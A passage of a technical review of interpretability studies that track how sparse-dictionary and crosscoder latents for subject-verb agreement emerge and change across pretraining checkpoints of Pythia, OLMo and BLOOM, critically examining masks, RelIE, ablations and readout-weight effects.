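where D is the KL divergence, p is the model's original distribution over tokens and p̂ is its distribution with the reconstruction. The second term pushes the weights of unnecessary components towards zero. For comparison, Bernas and colleagues also chose masks that minimise the reconstruction error of the activations instead of the change in predictions. They evaluated all masks on separate text, with one prediction per passage.

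| Models | What the mask preserves | Average weight per component | Unexplained variance | Change in predictions, relative to the original loss | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of seven models | Activations | 73.0% | 22% | 0.9% | 0.37 |
| Median of seven models | Predictions | 6.6% | 96% | 2.0% | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | Activations | 75.2% | 22% | 1.6% | 0.70 |
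| Pythia-160M | Predictions | 22.9% | 81% | 4.0% | 1.63 |

In Pythia-160M, masks that reproduce only about a fifth of the variance in the activations lower accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most of that variance therefore has little effect on the predictions, which supports the view that a component can be large without being useful.

But these activations are the outputs of single MLPs, which a model can often partly do without because the rest of the residual stream bypasses them. A reconstruction that leaves 96% of the variance unexplained is barely more accurate than the MLP's average output. In OLMo-1B, about a fifth of the masks that preserve predictions contain no component with a weight above one half. The masks may thus be small partly because one MLP matters little, and using the average output as a baseline would show how much the remaining components add. A mask for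 the whole residual stream would probably need to keep much more.

Size is still informative, since within each model a component's average squared contribution had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.96 with its mean squared attribution score for the loss. Some of this correlation is automatic because the contribution is a factor in the score. In a crosscoder, the decoder norm is likewise a factor in a latent's attribution score.

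The search handles redundancy better than removing components one at a time. If two components carry the same information, removing either one alone has no effect, but a mask must keep at least one of them, and the choice may be arbitrary. The search preserves the model's predictions whether they are right or wrong, so it finds components the model uses, even if they don't improve its performance.

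The masks do not directly show when particular components appear, and Bernas and colleagues warn against treating their results that way. They used the same penalty at every checkpoint, and in the three Pythia models the change in predictions tended to increase over training. Early and late masks are therefore not equally faithful, which makes a difference in their size hard to interpret.

The search could be more useful for this purpose with a joint crosscoder, because a weight for latent 512 would refer to the same latent at every checkpoint. Researchers would need to fix the largest acceptable change in predictions rather than fixing the penalty, and repeat the search from different starting weights to see which latents are interchangeable. They could then find the first checkpoint at which the model's predictions depend on a latent and compare that checkpoint with the latent's onset.

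## Comparing a latent's effect between checkpoints

A latent can influence the same task at several checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues introduced the relative indirect effect (RelIE) to measure how its influence is divided between those checkpoints. RelIE has the same form as the relative decoder norm, but uses the latent's effects on the task instead of decoder norms.

### The indirect effect and RelIE

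A latent's indirect effect is the change in an output measure when researchers set its activation to zero. For subject–verb agreement, the measure is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

and the indirect effect of latent i at checkpoint t is

IEₜᵢ = m without latent i − m with latent i

Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 6% after "The octopi" and "has" 3%, so m is −0.69. If removing a latent for plural nouns changes both probabilities to 4%, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 0.69. The effect is positive when the latent favours the correct verb and negative when it favours the wrong one.

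Bayazit and colleagues estimate these effects with integrated gradients and average them over many sentences. For two checkpoints, RelIE is the later checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE = |IE₂ᵢ| / (|IE₁ᵢ| + |IE₂ᵢ|)

For three checkpoints, it is a list of three shares that add up to 1:

RelIEₜ = |IEₜᵢ| / (|IE₁ᵢ| + |IE₂ᵢ| + |IE₃ᵢ|)

When two checkpoints are compared, a latent counts as specific to the earlier one if its RelIE is below 0.3, specific to the later one if it is above 0.7, and shared otherwise. Even a latent labelled specific to one checkpoint may matter at the other. Triplets have no stated cut-offs, and latents with similar shares can get different labels. Latent 10523 in Pythia-1B, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, counts as specific to the middle checkpoint, while latent 11987, with shares of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69, counts as shared between the last two.

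They also set average effects below 0.1 to zero. This avoids ratios between two negligible effects but can exaggerate small differences. For example, effects of 0.09 and 0.11 would give shares of 0 and 1 instead of 0.45 and 0.55.

The published numbers do not fit this rule as stated. If every remaining effect is at least 0.1, a latent with a share of 0.01 at one checkpoint must have a total effect of around 10. But the effects Bayazit and colleagues plot for Pythia range only from about −0.20 to 0.05. They may have applied the threshold at another stage or on another scale, so it would help to check the code they used before repeating the analysis.

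### Two latents from Pythia-1B

The crosscoder for Pythia-1B at 1B, 4B and 286B tokens has a latent for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance", and another for "man". The last three columns of the table give the two-checkpoint RelIE calculated from the shares.

| Latent | Share at 1B | Share at 4B | Share at 286B | 1B and 4B | 4B and 286B | 1B and 286B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
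| 6746, nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 3852, "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Latent 6746 has no measurable effect at 1B, and its effect at 286B is 4.6 times as large as at 4B. Most of that growth comes after the model's accuracy on agreement has levelled off. Three checkpoints are too few to tell when the effect grows between 4B and 286B.

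The effect of latent 3852 nearly vanishes at 4B and returns almost to its original size at 286B. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would make the latent look stable. Bayazit and colleagues find few latents with this pattern and describe them as generally less interpretable than the rest, often active on random tokens, punctuation or newlines. The other two latents with this pattern in their table respond to "woman" and to newlines.

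The dip could be real. At 1B the model may depend on representing particular words, such as "man", as singular, and by 4B it may rely on broader classes of nouns instead. That would explain the fall but not the return. The separate crosscoder for 1B and 4B also gives evidence that the fall is real, because its latent for words beginning with "man" has a RelIE of 0.10. If the return were real, the crosscoder for 4B and 286B might be expected to have a "man" latent specific to 286B. None of its important latents has that description, although 8 of the 17 have no description.

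A change in the sign of a latent's effect would produce the same shares. If a latent helps at 1B tokens and does harm at 286B, its effect passes through zero in between, and taking absolute values makes the effect seem to disappear and return. Such reversals do occur in OLMo-1B, where at least one latent is among the five with the highest effects at 4B tokens and among the five with the lowest at 3T.

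The latent may also function differently early and late in training. It is active on "man" as a noun but also in "manned aircraft", and the similar latent in the 1B–4B crosscoder promotes completions such as "-hood" and "-hattan", which have little to do with agreement. Or the dip may be an artifact of the dictionary, if the L1 penalty removed a weak decoder vector at 4B or another latent represented the same feature at that checkpoint. Latent scaling could test for both. Until these explanations are ruled out, the shares of latent 3852 are poor evidence that Pythia lost something it had learned and then relearned it.

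### How well RelIE predicts the effect of removal

Bayazit and colleagues checked RelIE with the same ablations they used for decoder norms. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the ratio of actual effects for the top ten latents per task, averaged over the four agreement tasks.

| Model | Checkpoints | Relative decoder norm | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M and 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
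| Pythia-1B | 1B and 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B and 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| Pythia-1B | Average | 0.787 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B and 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B and 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B and 3T | 0.797 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-1B | Average | 0.888 | 0.939 |

The OLMo averages here are the means of the three rows above them. Bayazit and colleagues report averages of 0.843 and 0.952, which do not match the means of their individual correlations.

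RelIE does better than the norm in 20 of the 24 individual comparisons. Three of the four exceptions are between OLMo's 4B and 33B checkpoints, where the norm also has the higher average. This may be because the output's sensitivity to each latent's direction changed little over this period, in which case the norm alone would track the effect well. But the difference is small, and each correlation covers only a few latents. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) confirm that they give summary statistics for the crosscoders' training results but mostly not for their other results.

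The choice of latents favours RelIE. The test uses latents with large estimated effects, and RelIE is a ratio of those same estimates. This excludes latents whose effects the estimate misses, as well as latents with tiny effects, for which a ratio of two estimates would be mostly noise. A fairer comparison would also include latents chosen by decoder norm, and random latents that are active on the test sentences.

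RelIE estimates the quantity that the ablations measure, so a high correlation between the two mainly confirms that integrated gradients works well for these latents, including at early checkpoints. The decoder norm does not depend on any task. It can still be the better guide to when a representation forms, because a model may represent something before its output depends on it.

### Sign, size and the model's performance

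RelIE discards the sign of each effect. A latent with an effect of 0.05 at one checkpoint and −0.05 at the next has a RelIE of 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both. All 14 described latents in Bayazit and colleagues' plot of Pythia's highest and lowest effects also appear in their main table for Pythia, so the table mixes latents that help agreement with latents that harm it. The table lists only each latent's share of the effect, without the sign, so a latent "specific to 286B" could be one that causes errors late in training.

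RelIE also doesn't show how large the effects are. Effects of 0.002 and 0.008 give a RelIE of 0.8, as do effects of 0.2 and 0.8, though the second latent's effects are a hundred times as large. The analysis covers only the latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint, which probably excludes the worst cases, but the tenth-largest effect at a weak checkpoint may still be very small.

RelIE also doesn't adjust for how well the model performs. Suppose the average log-probability difference in favour of the correct verb grows from 0.5 to 3 between two checkpoints, and a latent contributes a tenth of it at both. Its effects are 0.05 and 0.3, so RelIE is 0.86 and the latent counts as specific to the later checkpoint, although its relative contribution has not changed. Accuracy at Pythia's 128M checkpoint is close to chance, so a latent can have one of the largest effects there even though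 the model can't do the task. Publishing the signed effects alongside the RelIE values, with each checkpoint's accuracy and average log-probability difference, would solve most of these problems.

The effect of removing a single latent can also be misleading when another latent carries the same information. If the model later develops a second latent like this, removing the first does less damage and its share falls, even though the model uses the information as much as before. When Stecher and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, they found no clear difference in importance between broad latents, such as long-lived ones, and narrow ones. But in Pythia-160M, removing 51 long-lived latents together across several layers raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 52 latents matched for layer and frequency had almost no effect. The contrast was weaker in Pythia-410M, at 0.52 nats against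 0.24.

### From single words to classes of nouns

The main table for Pythia covers 24 latents. Here they are by the checkpoint or pair of checkpoints to which Bayazit and colleagues assign them:

| Checkpoints | Latents | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1B and 4B | 4 | Words in "-ans", words in "-ists", plural nouns for artistic professions, singular nouns after "This" |
| 1B and 286B | 3 | "man", "woman", newlines |
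| 4B | 7 | Regular plural nouns (two), plural nouns for people, compound nouns, full stops, no description (two) |
| 4B and 286B | 1 | No description |
| 286B | 9 | Names (three), newlines (two), nouns formed from verbs, prepositions, plural nouns in technical text, no description (one) |

They conclude that the model moves from detecting specific tokens to detecting grammatical classes. The table supports this best for the change between 1B and 4B, when latents for word endings and individual words are replaced by latents for plural and compound nouns. The later additions are more mixed. Of the nine latents specific to 286B, three respond to grammatical classes and five to names or newlines.

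The change appears somewhat earlier in the pairwise crosscoders. At 128M, the important latents respond to endings such as "-ese" and to single words such as "people" and "men". By 1B, a latent already responds to regular plural nouns in general, with a RelIE of 1.00. This agrees with what He and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B at the same point in training.

Latents' effects keep changing after accuracy levels off, which happens at about 4B tokens in Pythia and 33B in OLMo. In a wider set of up to 100 latents per task, most of the important ones in Pythia are shared between the 4B and 286B checkpoints, but many others are specific to one checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues take this as a sign that new features continue to arise.

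Some of these changes may instead be temporal splitting. OLMo's crosscoder has one latent for regular plural nouns that matters only at 4B and another that matters only at 33B. A third, for plural countable objects, matters mostly at 3T. The model may have used one representation of plural nouns throughout, which the dictionary split across several latents. OLMo's latent for nouns formed from verbs is also specific to 4B, the earliest checkpoint in its triplet, while Pythia's is strongest at the end. Abstract latents therefore do not always appear late, or do not always last.

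Stecher and colleagues provide some separate evidence that late changes matter. They replaced the decoder vectors of 51 long-lived latents in Pythia-160M with those of the latents' counterparts at step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the latents. The tokens on which these latents are active had changed much less since step 1,000. But the vectors came from separately trained SAEs, so part of the increase in loss may reflect differences between the dictionaries.

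Bayazit and colleagues suggest that OLMo may retain more surface detectors than Pythia, such as those for newlines and suffixes. The difference is slight. By their descriptions, 5 of OLMo's 23 latents respond mainly to newlines or punctuation, compared with 4 of Pythia's 24. Three of OLMo's five have an effect only at 3T, so they were not retained from early training. A direct comparison is also difficult because OLMo's run is about ten times as long and its triplet starts at 4B.

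### Sharing between languages in BLOOM

BLOOM-1B was trained on many languages, so its latents can also show whether the model handles agreement in each language separately. Early in training, many latents respond to only one language. In the crosscoder trained on the 550M-token and 6B-token checkpoints, five of the six latents specific to 550M respond only to French or only to English, while all five described latents specific to 6B respond to at least four languages. One of these five detects verbs that mean "like" or "love".

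The pattern is less consistent at later checkpoints. A latent for relative pronouns in five languages has nearly the same share of its effect at 6B, 55B and 341B, so it was already shared across languages at 6B. A latent for plural nouns in six languages has 83% of its effect at 6B and then fades. A latent for the English word "that" is still important at 55B and 341B.

Bayazit and colleagues ranked latents separately for six languages and counted how many of the top ten each pair shared. For number agreement, the overlap was moderate at 6B, fell slightly at 55B among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was clearly higher at 341B. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the others.

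But the extra overlap at 341B is weak evidence of shared grammar. English and French share nine latents specific to that checkpoint. Seven have no description, and the other two detect punctuation or brackets. These latents may reflect something general about how the model processes text late in training, or a peculiarity of the dictionary.

For Hindi, Bayazit and colleagues point to the language's more complex agreement, in which a verb can agree with its object as well as its subject, and to its small share of BLOOM's training data. All 16 described latents in their Hindi list respond only to Hindi, and many mark tense, aspect or possession. The two latents that also appear in the English and French lists have no description.

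*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) found a similar overall trend in the individual neurons of BLOOM. In three sizes of the model, the neurons encoding linguistic properties tended to overlap more across languages as training continued, but with severe drops at various points, especially in smaller models. The dip at 55B could be one of these drops, though the two methods measure different things.

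The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of sharing between languages on 21 models. One measure scored both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, at 0.03. Another scored them at 0.44 and 0.15, which better matched how well each model transferred skills learned in English to other languages. Counting shared top-ten latents has not been tested in a comparable way.

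More closely spaced checkpoints would help date the changes. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found BLOOM's checkpoints too sparse for detailed analysis and trained a new model on 16 languages, with about 257 million parameters and checkpoints at powers of two and every 5,000 steps. A crosscoder trained jointly on the checkpoints of such a model could show whether the dip at 55B is brief or part of a longer decline.

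### Hand-written descriptions and agreement benchmarks

All these trends depend on descriptions that Bayazit and colleagues wrote themselves after reading the passages that activate each latent most. The annotator did not see the RelIE values, so expectations about early and late latents should not have influenced the descriptions. For languages that nobody on the team spoke natively, they used translators and had at least one native speaker check the result.

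The descriptions are still subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and it reports no measure of agreement between annotators. One table lists a BLOOM latent for "ev" as active in French, Portuguese and Spanish, while another also lists English. The annotator also rated how complex each latent was, but the tables omit these ratings. Comparing the ratings with RelIE would test the move towards abstraction more directly than a selection of descriptions does.

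Each description also covers all the checkpoints. Many latents have no description, including 11 of the 24 on the French list. If undescribed latents are more common at some checkpoints, the trend among the described ones could be misleading.

The benchmarks also bias the ranking of latents. BLiMP, the source of the 3,577 English examples, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and MultiBLiMP extends the idea to other languages. Bayazit and colleagues kept only examples in which a single token separates the right answer from the wrong one. Latents for nouns that a benchmark uses often can then rank higher. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that this is why a BLOOM latent for "boss" in several languages ranks highly, and the Pythia latents for "man", "woman" and artistic professions may rank highly for the same reason. Their results describe changes in how the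 models handle subject–verb agreement, and other abilities may develop in a different order.

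## Applying the method to the model's output weights

Attribution scores and indirect effects measure a latent through the model's output, which the readout matrix produces in the last step. Pretraining changes this matrix too, so a latent can gain influence on the output even if the latent stays the same. He and colleagues used their dictionaries for Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo-2-7B to find out when the matrix changes, and then tested how much the change distorts dates based on outputs.

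### From activations to weights

The logit of token v is the dot product of its readout row wᵥ with the final hidden state h:

ℓᵥ = h · wᵥ

The dictionary learns from these rows and needs no text, so it covers the whole vocabulary and a rare token counts as much as "the". Researchers still need text to test what the latents do.

A latent in this dictionary is active on a set of vocabulary tokens, not at positions in a text. It affects the logits directly, with no later layers in between. If its code for token v is zᵥᵢ and its decoder vector is Dᵢ, it adds zᵥᵢ(h · Dᵢ), multiplied by the checkpoint's overall scale, to the token's logit. Suppose a latent for animal names has code 2 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". At a scale of 1, it raises the two logits by 1 and 0.5 when h · Dᵢ is 0.5, and lowers them by the same amounts when h · Dᵢ is −0.5. Each latent identifies a group of tokens whose logits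 move together, and its decoder norm determines how far they move.

The same arithmetic can explain a single prediction. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted an ordinary SAE to the readout of one finished model. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit of "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B was 20.37 higher than that of "insect". The latents contributed 20.43 to this difference and the reconstruction error contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from latents for software defects.

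Subtracting the average row before fitting, as He and colleagues do, does not affect predictions, because adding the same vector to every row shifts all logits equally. The rows are still ambiguous after this step, because the model's final normalization multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and halving the matching entry in every readout row changes the rows' lengths and directions but leaves all logits the same. Some of the change the dictionary records could therefore have no effect on the model's predictions.

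### Early, persistent and late latents

He and colleagues use fixed rules to classify each latent's curve of rescaled decoder norms. The table gives simplified versions of the main rules and the share of latents that fit each one in each model's main dictionary.

| Type | Rule for the rescaled norm | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Nearly constant, or at least 0.45 at its early and late maxima and on average in between | 7% | 64% | 98% |
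| Early-decaying | At least 0.5 by step 32, at least 0.3 lower from step 3,000 on, with its peak by step 128 | 43% | 24% | 0% |
| Late-emerging | At least 0.5 from step 3,000 on, at least 0.3 lower up to step 32, with its peak at step 1,000 or later | 50% | 11% | 2% |

In OLMo-2-7B, most latents are late-emerging. The rules for persistent latents come first and are fairly loose, so a latent can lose half its norm and still count as persistent.

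The shares in the table depend on the dictionary's width as well as its sparsity coefficient, so they do not show that larger models have more persistent readouts. In Pythia-1B, tripling the number of latents from 8,192 to 24,576 raised the persistent share from 22% to 64%.

### A period of rapid change around step 1,000

To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues combine six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints:

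| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Norm turnover | Change in the latents' rescaled decoder norms |
| Activity turnover | Change in how many tokens each latent is active on |
| Rotation | Change in the decoder directions |
| Movement relative to the final direction | Change in each decoder vector's similarity to its final direction |
| Turnover at the top | Change in which latents have the largest norms |
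| Peaks | Share of latents that reach their largest norm at the later checkpoint |

The reorganisation score is the geometric mean of six measures, each summed over windows in which the step number roughly triples and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high only if all six values are fairly high. For example, five values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

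Some measures will peak together by chance. To allow for this, He and colleagues shifted each measure in time by a separate random amount, wrapping values that ran off the end back to the start. This keeps the shape of each curve but breaks the alignment between them. They did this 200 times and selected the window whose real score exceeded the shifted scores by the most standard deviations. The p-value reflects how often the shifted data scored at least as high, and it can be no smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005. They also resampled the latents 400 times to check stability.

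| Model | Selected window | p | Resamples selecting the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | Steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Steps 9,000 to 28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

The Pythia window covers 0.4% to 1.1% of training. Of 21 dictionaries with different settings and seeds, 20 gave this window and one gave the next. All 21 describe the same three readouts, so their agreement shows that the result is robust to the choice of dictionary, but not that it holds for many models. The end of the window, step 1,600, is also imprecise because it follows from the fixed width of the windows, while the dictionaries include checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

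At most 2% of latents peak in this period in any of the three models, and the main change is that earlier latents decay. Latents that peaked by step 128 still have at least 98% of their maximum norm on average at step 256, but by step 3,000 the average is 29% in Pythia-160M and 63% in Pythia-1B. The movement of the readout's ten main directions, a measure that uses no dictionary, peaks slightly earlier, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512. The evidence therefore supports a broad early reorganisation better than exact boundaries. The directions in Pythia's middle layers also turn at about step 1,000, which is within this period.

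For OLMo-2-7B, nearly all resamples give the same window, but the measures coincide there no more than chance could explain. The window covers 1% to 3% of the main training stage, a similar fraction to Pythia's, but it starts after about 18 times as many steps. Because OLMo-2-7B is the only model tested outside the Pythia family, it is unclear whether readouts generally reorganise at a certain fraction of training.

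The rows also acquire meaning early in training. He and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-160M's readout rows to recognise 35 categories from the WordNet dictionary, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% at initialization to 87% at the end, and 33 of the categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. From step 512 on, the median exceeded that of probes given only properties such as a token's frequency and length. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the data lowered the final median to 84% but left the early rise unchanged.

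### Eight latents for subject–verb agreement

He and colleagues then tested whether a few readout latents account for a model's choice between two answers. They took hidden states from Pythia-1B at step 1,000 and scored them with the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout. For "are" against "is", latent i contributes

(z_are,ᵢ − z_is,ᵢ)(h · Dᵢ)

to the logit difference, again multiplied by the overall scale. This attribution is exact for the reconstructed readout because the calculation is linear, so it needs no integrated gradients.

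They selected the eight latents with the largest average contribution on a random half of the examples. On the other half, they removed these latents or kept only them. As a control, they did the same with eight random latents matched for decoder norm, frequency and the sign of their contribution. The sign matters because a latent that is inactive on both answer tokens cannot affect the choice. Random latents matched only for norm and frequency changed almost nothing. The table shows accuracy on the second half:

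| Task | All latents | Eight removed | Eight matched latents removed | Only the eight kept | Only the matched latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 90.0% | 48.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 46.3% |
| Completing "84 is greater than" | 51.2% | 8.4% | 50.0% | 89.4% | 50.7% |
| Indirect object identification | 42.9% | 39.4% | 42.4% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

For agreement, eight of 24,576 latents are necessary and sufficient for the choice, and the matched latents are neither. In the number task, the selected latents push the model towards the right answer but others cancel their effect, so accuracy is at chance until those others are removed. For indirect objects, the positive contributions are spread over 4,387 latents. But accuracy on that task is below chance from the start, so the test cannot show which latents matter once the model has learned the task.

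The real model never combines a step-1,000 hidden state with the final readout, so He et al. also removed the eight decoder directions from the hidden states and scored the edited states with the step-1,000 readout. Agreement accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the hidden state's length. The model was therefore already using this small part of its hidden state at step 1,000. However, both halves of the data use the same verbs, so the experiment does not show that the eight latents handle agreement for other verbs.

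### Why an activation latent can seem to start late

After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score than "are". Scoring the same hidden state with the final readout reverses the order. A logit can change between two checkpoints because the hidden state changes, because the readout row changes, or because of both together:

Δℓᵥ = Δh · wᵥ + h · Δwᵥ + Δh · Δwᵥ

The logits alone cannot separate these terms. The attribution scores of Ge and colleagues and the indirect effects of Bayazit and colleagues have the same problem, because both measures are calculated through each checkpoint's own readout.

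Suppose an invented latent for plural nouns in a middle layer changes the final hidden state by (0.4, 0.8) at step 1,000 and by (0.5, 1.0) at the end of training. The row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (0.5, −0.3) at step 1,000 and (0.2, 0.4) at the end. The latent's effect on the logit difference is then:

| Change in the hidden state | With the readout from step 1,000 | With the final readout |
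|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000: (0.4, 0.8) | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| End of training: (0.5, 1.0) | −0.05 | 0.50 |

With each checkpoint's own readout, the latent's effects are −0.04 and 0.50, so the later checkpoint has a RelIE of 0.93 and the latent counts as new. If the final readout is used for both checkpoints, RelIE is 0.56 and the latent counts as shared, because its effect on the hidden state grew by only a quarter.

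The original measurement is still correct about the output, since the model at step 1,000 does not use the latent to choose "are". But treating the date as the time when the representation formed would be a mistake. Decoder norms from activations do not depend on the readout, so a latent with similar norms at two checkpoints but a very one-sided RelIE may well have this problem.

### Probes and swapped readouts

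To test whether such cases occur, He and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the right answer from the final hidden state and compared their accuracy with that of the model's readout. They also applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the same states, choosing the best one on half the examples and scoring it on the rest. In the agreement tests below, the probe's accuracy was near chance at initialization.

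| Model and type of sentence | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, more varied nouns and verbs | 98% | 48% | 48% | 100% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, more varied nouns and verbs | 95% | 49% | 48% | 100% | 90% |

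This is good evidence that the models encode the subject's number before they use it to choose a verb. The gap does not appear on every test, since the probe and the model's own answers improved together on "herself" against "himself". For the sentences in the table, the model's own accuracy had already risen by step 1,000, so the delay may be shorter than 500 steps. For indirect objects, the probe scored 93% before any training, so the early gap on that task does not show that the model had learned anything.

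Bayazit and colleagues compared Pythia-1B at the same two steps, labelled 1B and 4B tokens, one before and one after the readout reorganised. Some of the plural-noun latents they found only at 4B might therefore have carried information about grammatical number earlier. This would need a direct test, because the probes were applied to the last layer and the crosscoder covers layer 8.

A slow readout is also not the whole explanation, because none of the other intermediate readouts helped with agreement at step 512. The hidden states probably had to change too, so that number information lined up with the difference between the verbs' rows.

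Replacing Pythia-1B's readout at step 1,000 with the final readout raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues rotated the final readout as a whole to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible before swapping it in, accuracy fell to 57%. The gain therefore depends on the directions of the final readout's rows in the model's space, not just on how the rows are arranged relative to one another.

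Next-token prediction gives clearer evidence that the readout lags, though mostly outside English. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, using the step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats for the step-256 states and 0.15 nats for the step-512 states. Only 2.3% of this text was English, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training data. For English alone, the best readout lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats for the step-256 states and 0.06 nats for the step-512 states, and the step-1,000 readout raised the loss for the step-256 states by 0.73 nats.

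*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in Pythia-410M. Probes for the number of the upcoming verb improved fastest around step 297, while the model's accuracy on agreement rose fastest around step 1,414. This support is weaker than the step numbers suggest, because a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb already reached 85% accuracy, and the probe passed that level only after about 1,000 steps. The probe's early improvement could partly reflect information about the last word instead of the subject.

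### Training models with faster and slower readouts

Swaps on fixed states cannot show what would happen if the readout learned faster during training. He et al. therefore trained 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, with the same initial weights and data order. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate.

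| Readout learning rate | Median step at which latents peak | Loss at step 128, relative to the normal run | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 128 | 0.88 nats higher | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | – | 3.38 |
| 4 times | 32 | 1.20 nats lower | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier and lowered the loss early in training, but it made little difference by the end. It also reduced the early gap between what a probe could read from the hidden states and what the model predicted. In the slowest run, applying the step-512 readout to the step-256 hidden states lowered their loss by 0.91 nats. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best. A fourth run with half the usual warmup had the same median peak as the normal run.

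This is the most direct evidence that the readout's learning speed affects when information reaches the output, but there was only one run per setting. The three dictionaries fitted to each run agree on the median peak, so it doesn't depend on the dictionary's seed, but another training run might give a different result. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models but about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. The probe predicted only how common the next token was, so the runs do not test whether a faster readout would bring forward the date for subject–verb agreement. Changing the readout's learning speed also changed the hidden states, because the readout affects the gradients that train the other layers.

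### How an attribution study could control for the readout

An attribution study could separate the readout's contribution with little extra computation. After removing a latent at checkpoint t, one would record the change it causes in the final hidden state, Δhₜ, measured after the final normalization. The change in the logit difference under the readout of any checkpoint s is then

Δhₜ · (w_are − w_is)

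with both rows taken from checkpoint s. This gives a table like the invented one above for every latent, without running the model again for each readout. If the effect grows when t changes and s stays fixed, the latent or the layers after it have changed. If it grows when s changes and t stays fixed, the readout has.

It would be better to use several readouts as references, including neighbouring ones, and to repeat the calculation after aligning them, because the final readout's benefit for early states can disappear after rotation.

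A probe can measure a latent's effect without using the readout. One would train it at each checkpoint to distinguish singular from plural subjects using the final hidden state, then measure how much removing a latent changes its score on new sentences. The scores need a common scale, for instance by dividing them by their standard deviation at each checkpoint, and the probe's accuracy at step 0 should be reported with them. Because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, its results should only supplement the effects measured on the model's output.

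These controls matter most for Pythia checkpoints before about step 2,000. Hidden states from later checkpoints usually work best with the readout from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one, but some gaps between the probe and the model's own readout persist. At the end of Pythia-6.9B's training, the probe reaches 100% on sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", while the model's own readout reaches 75%.
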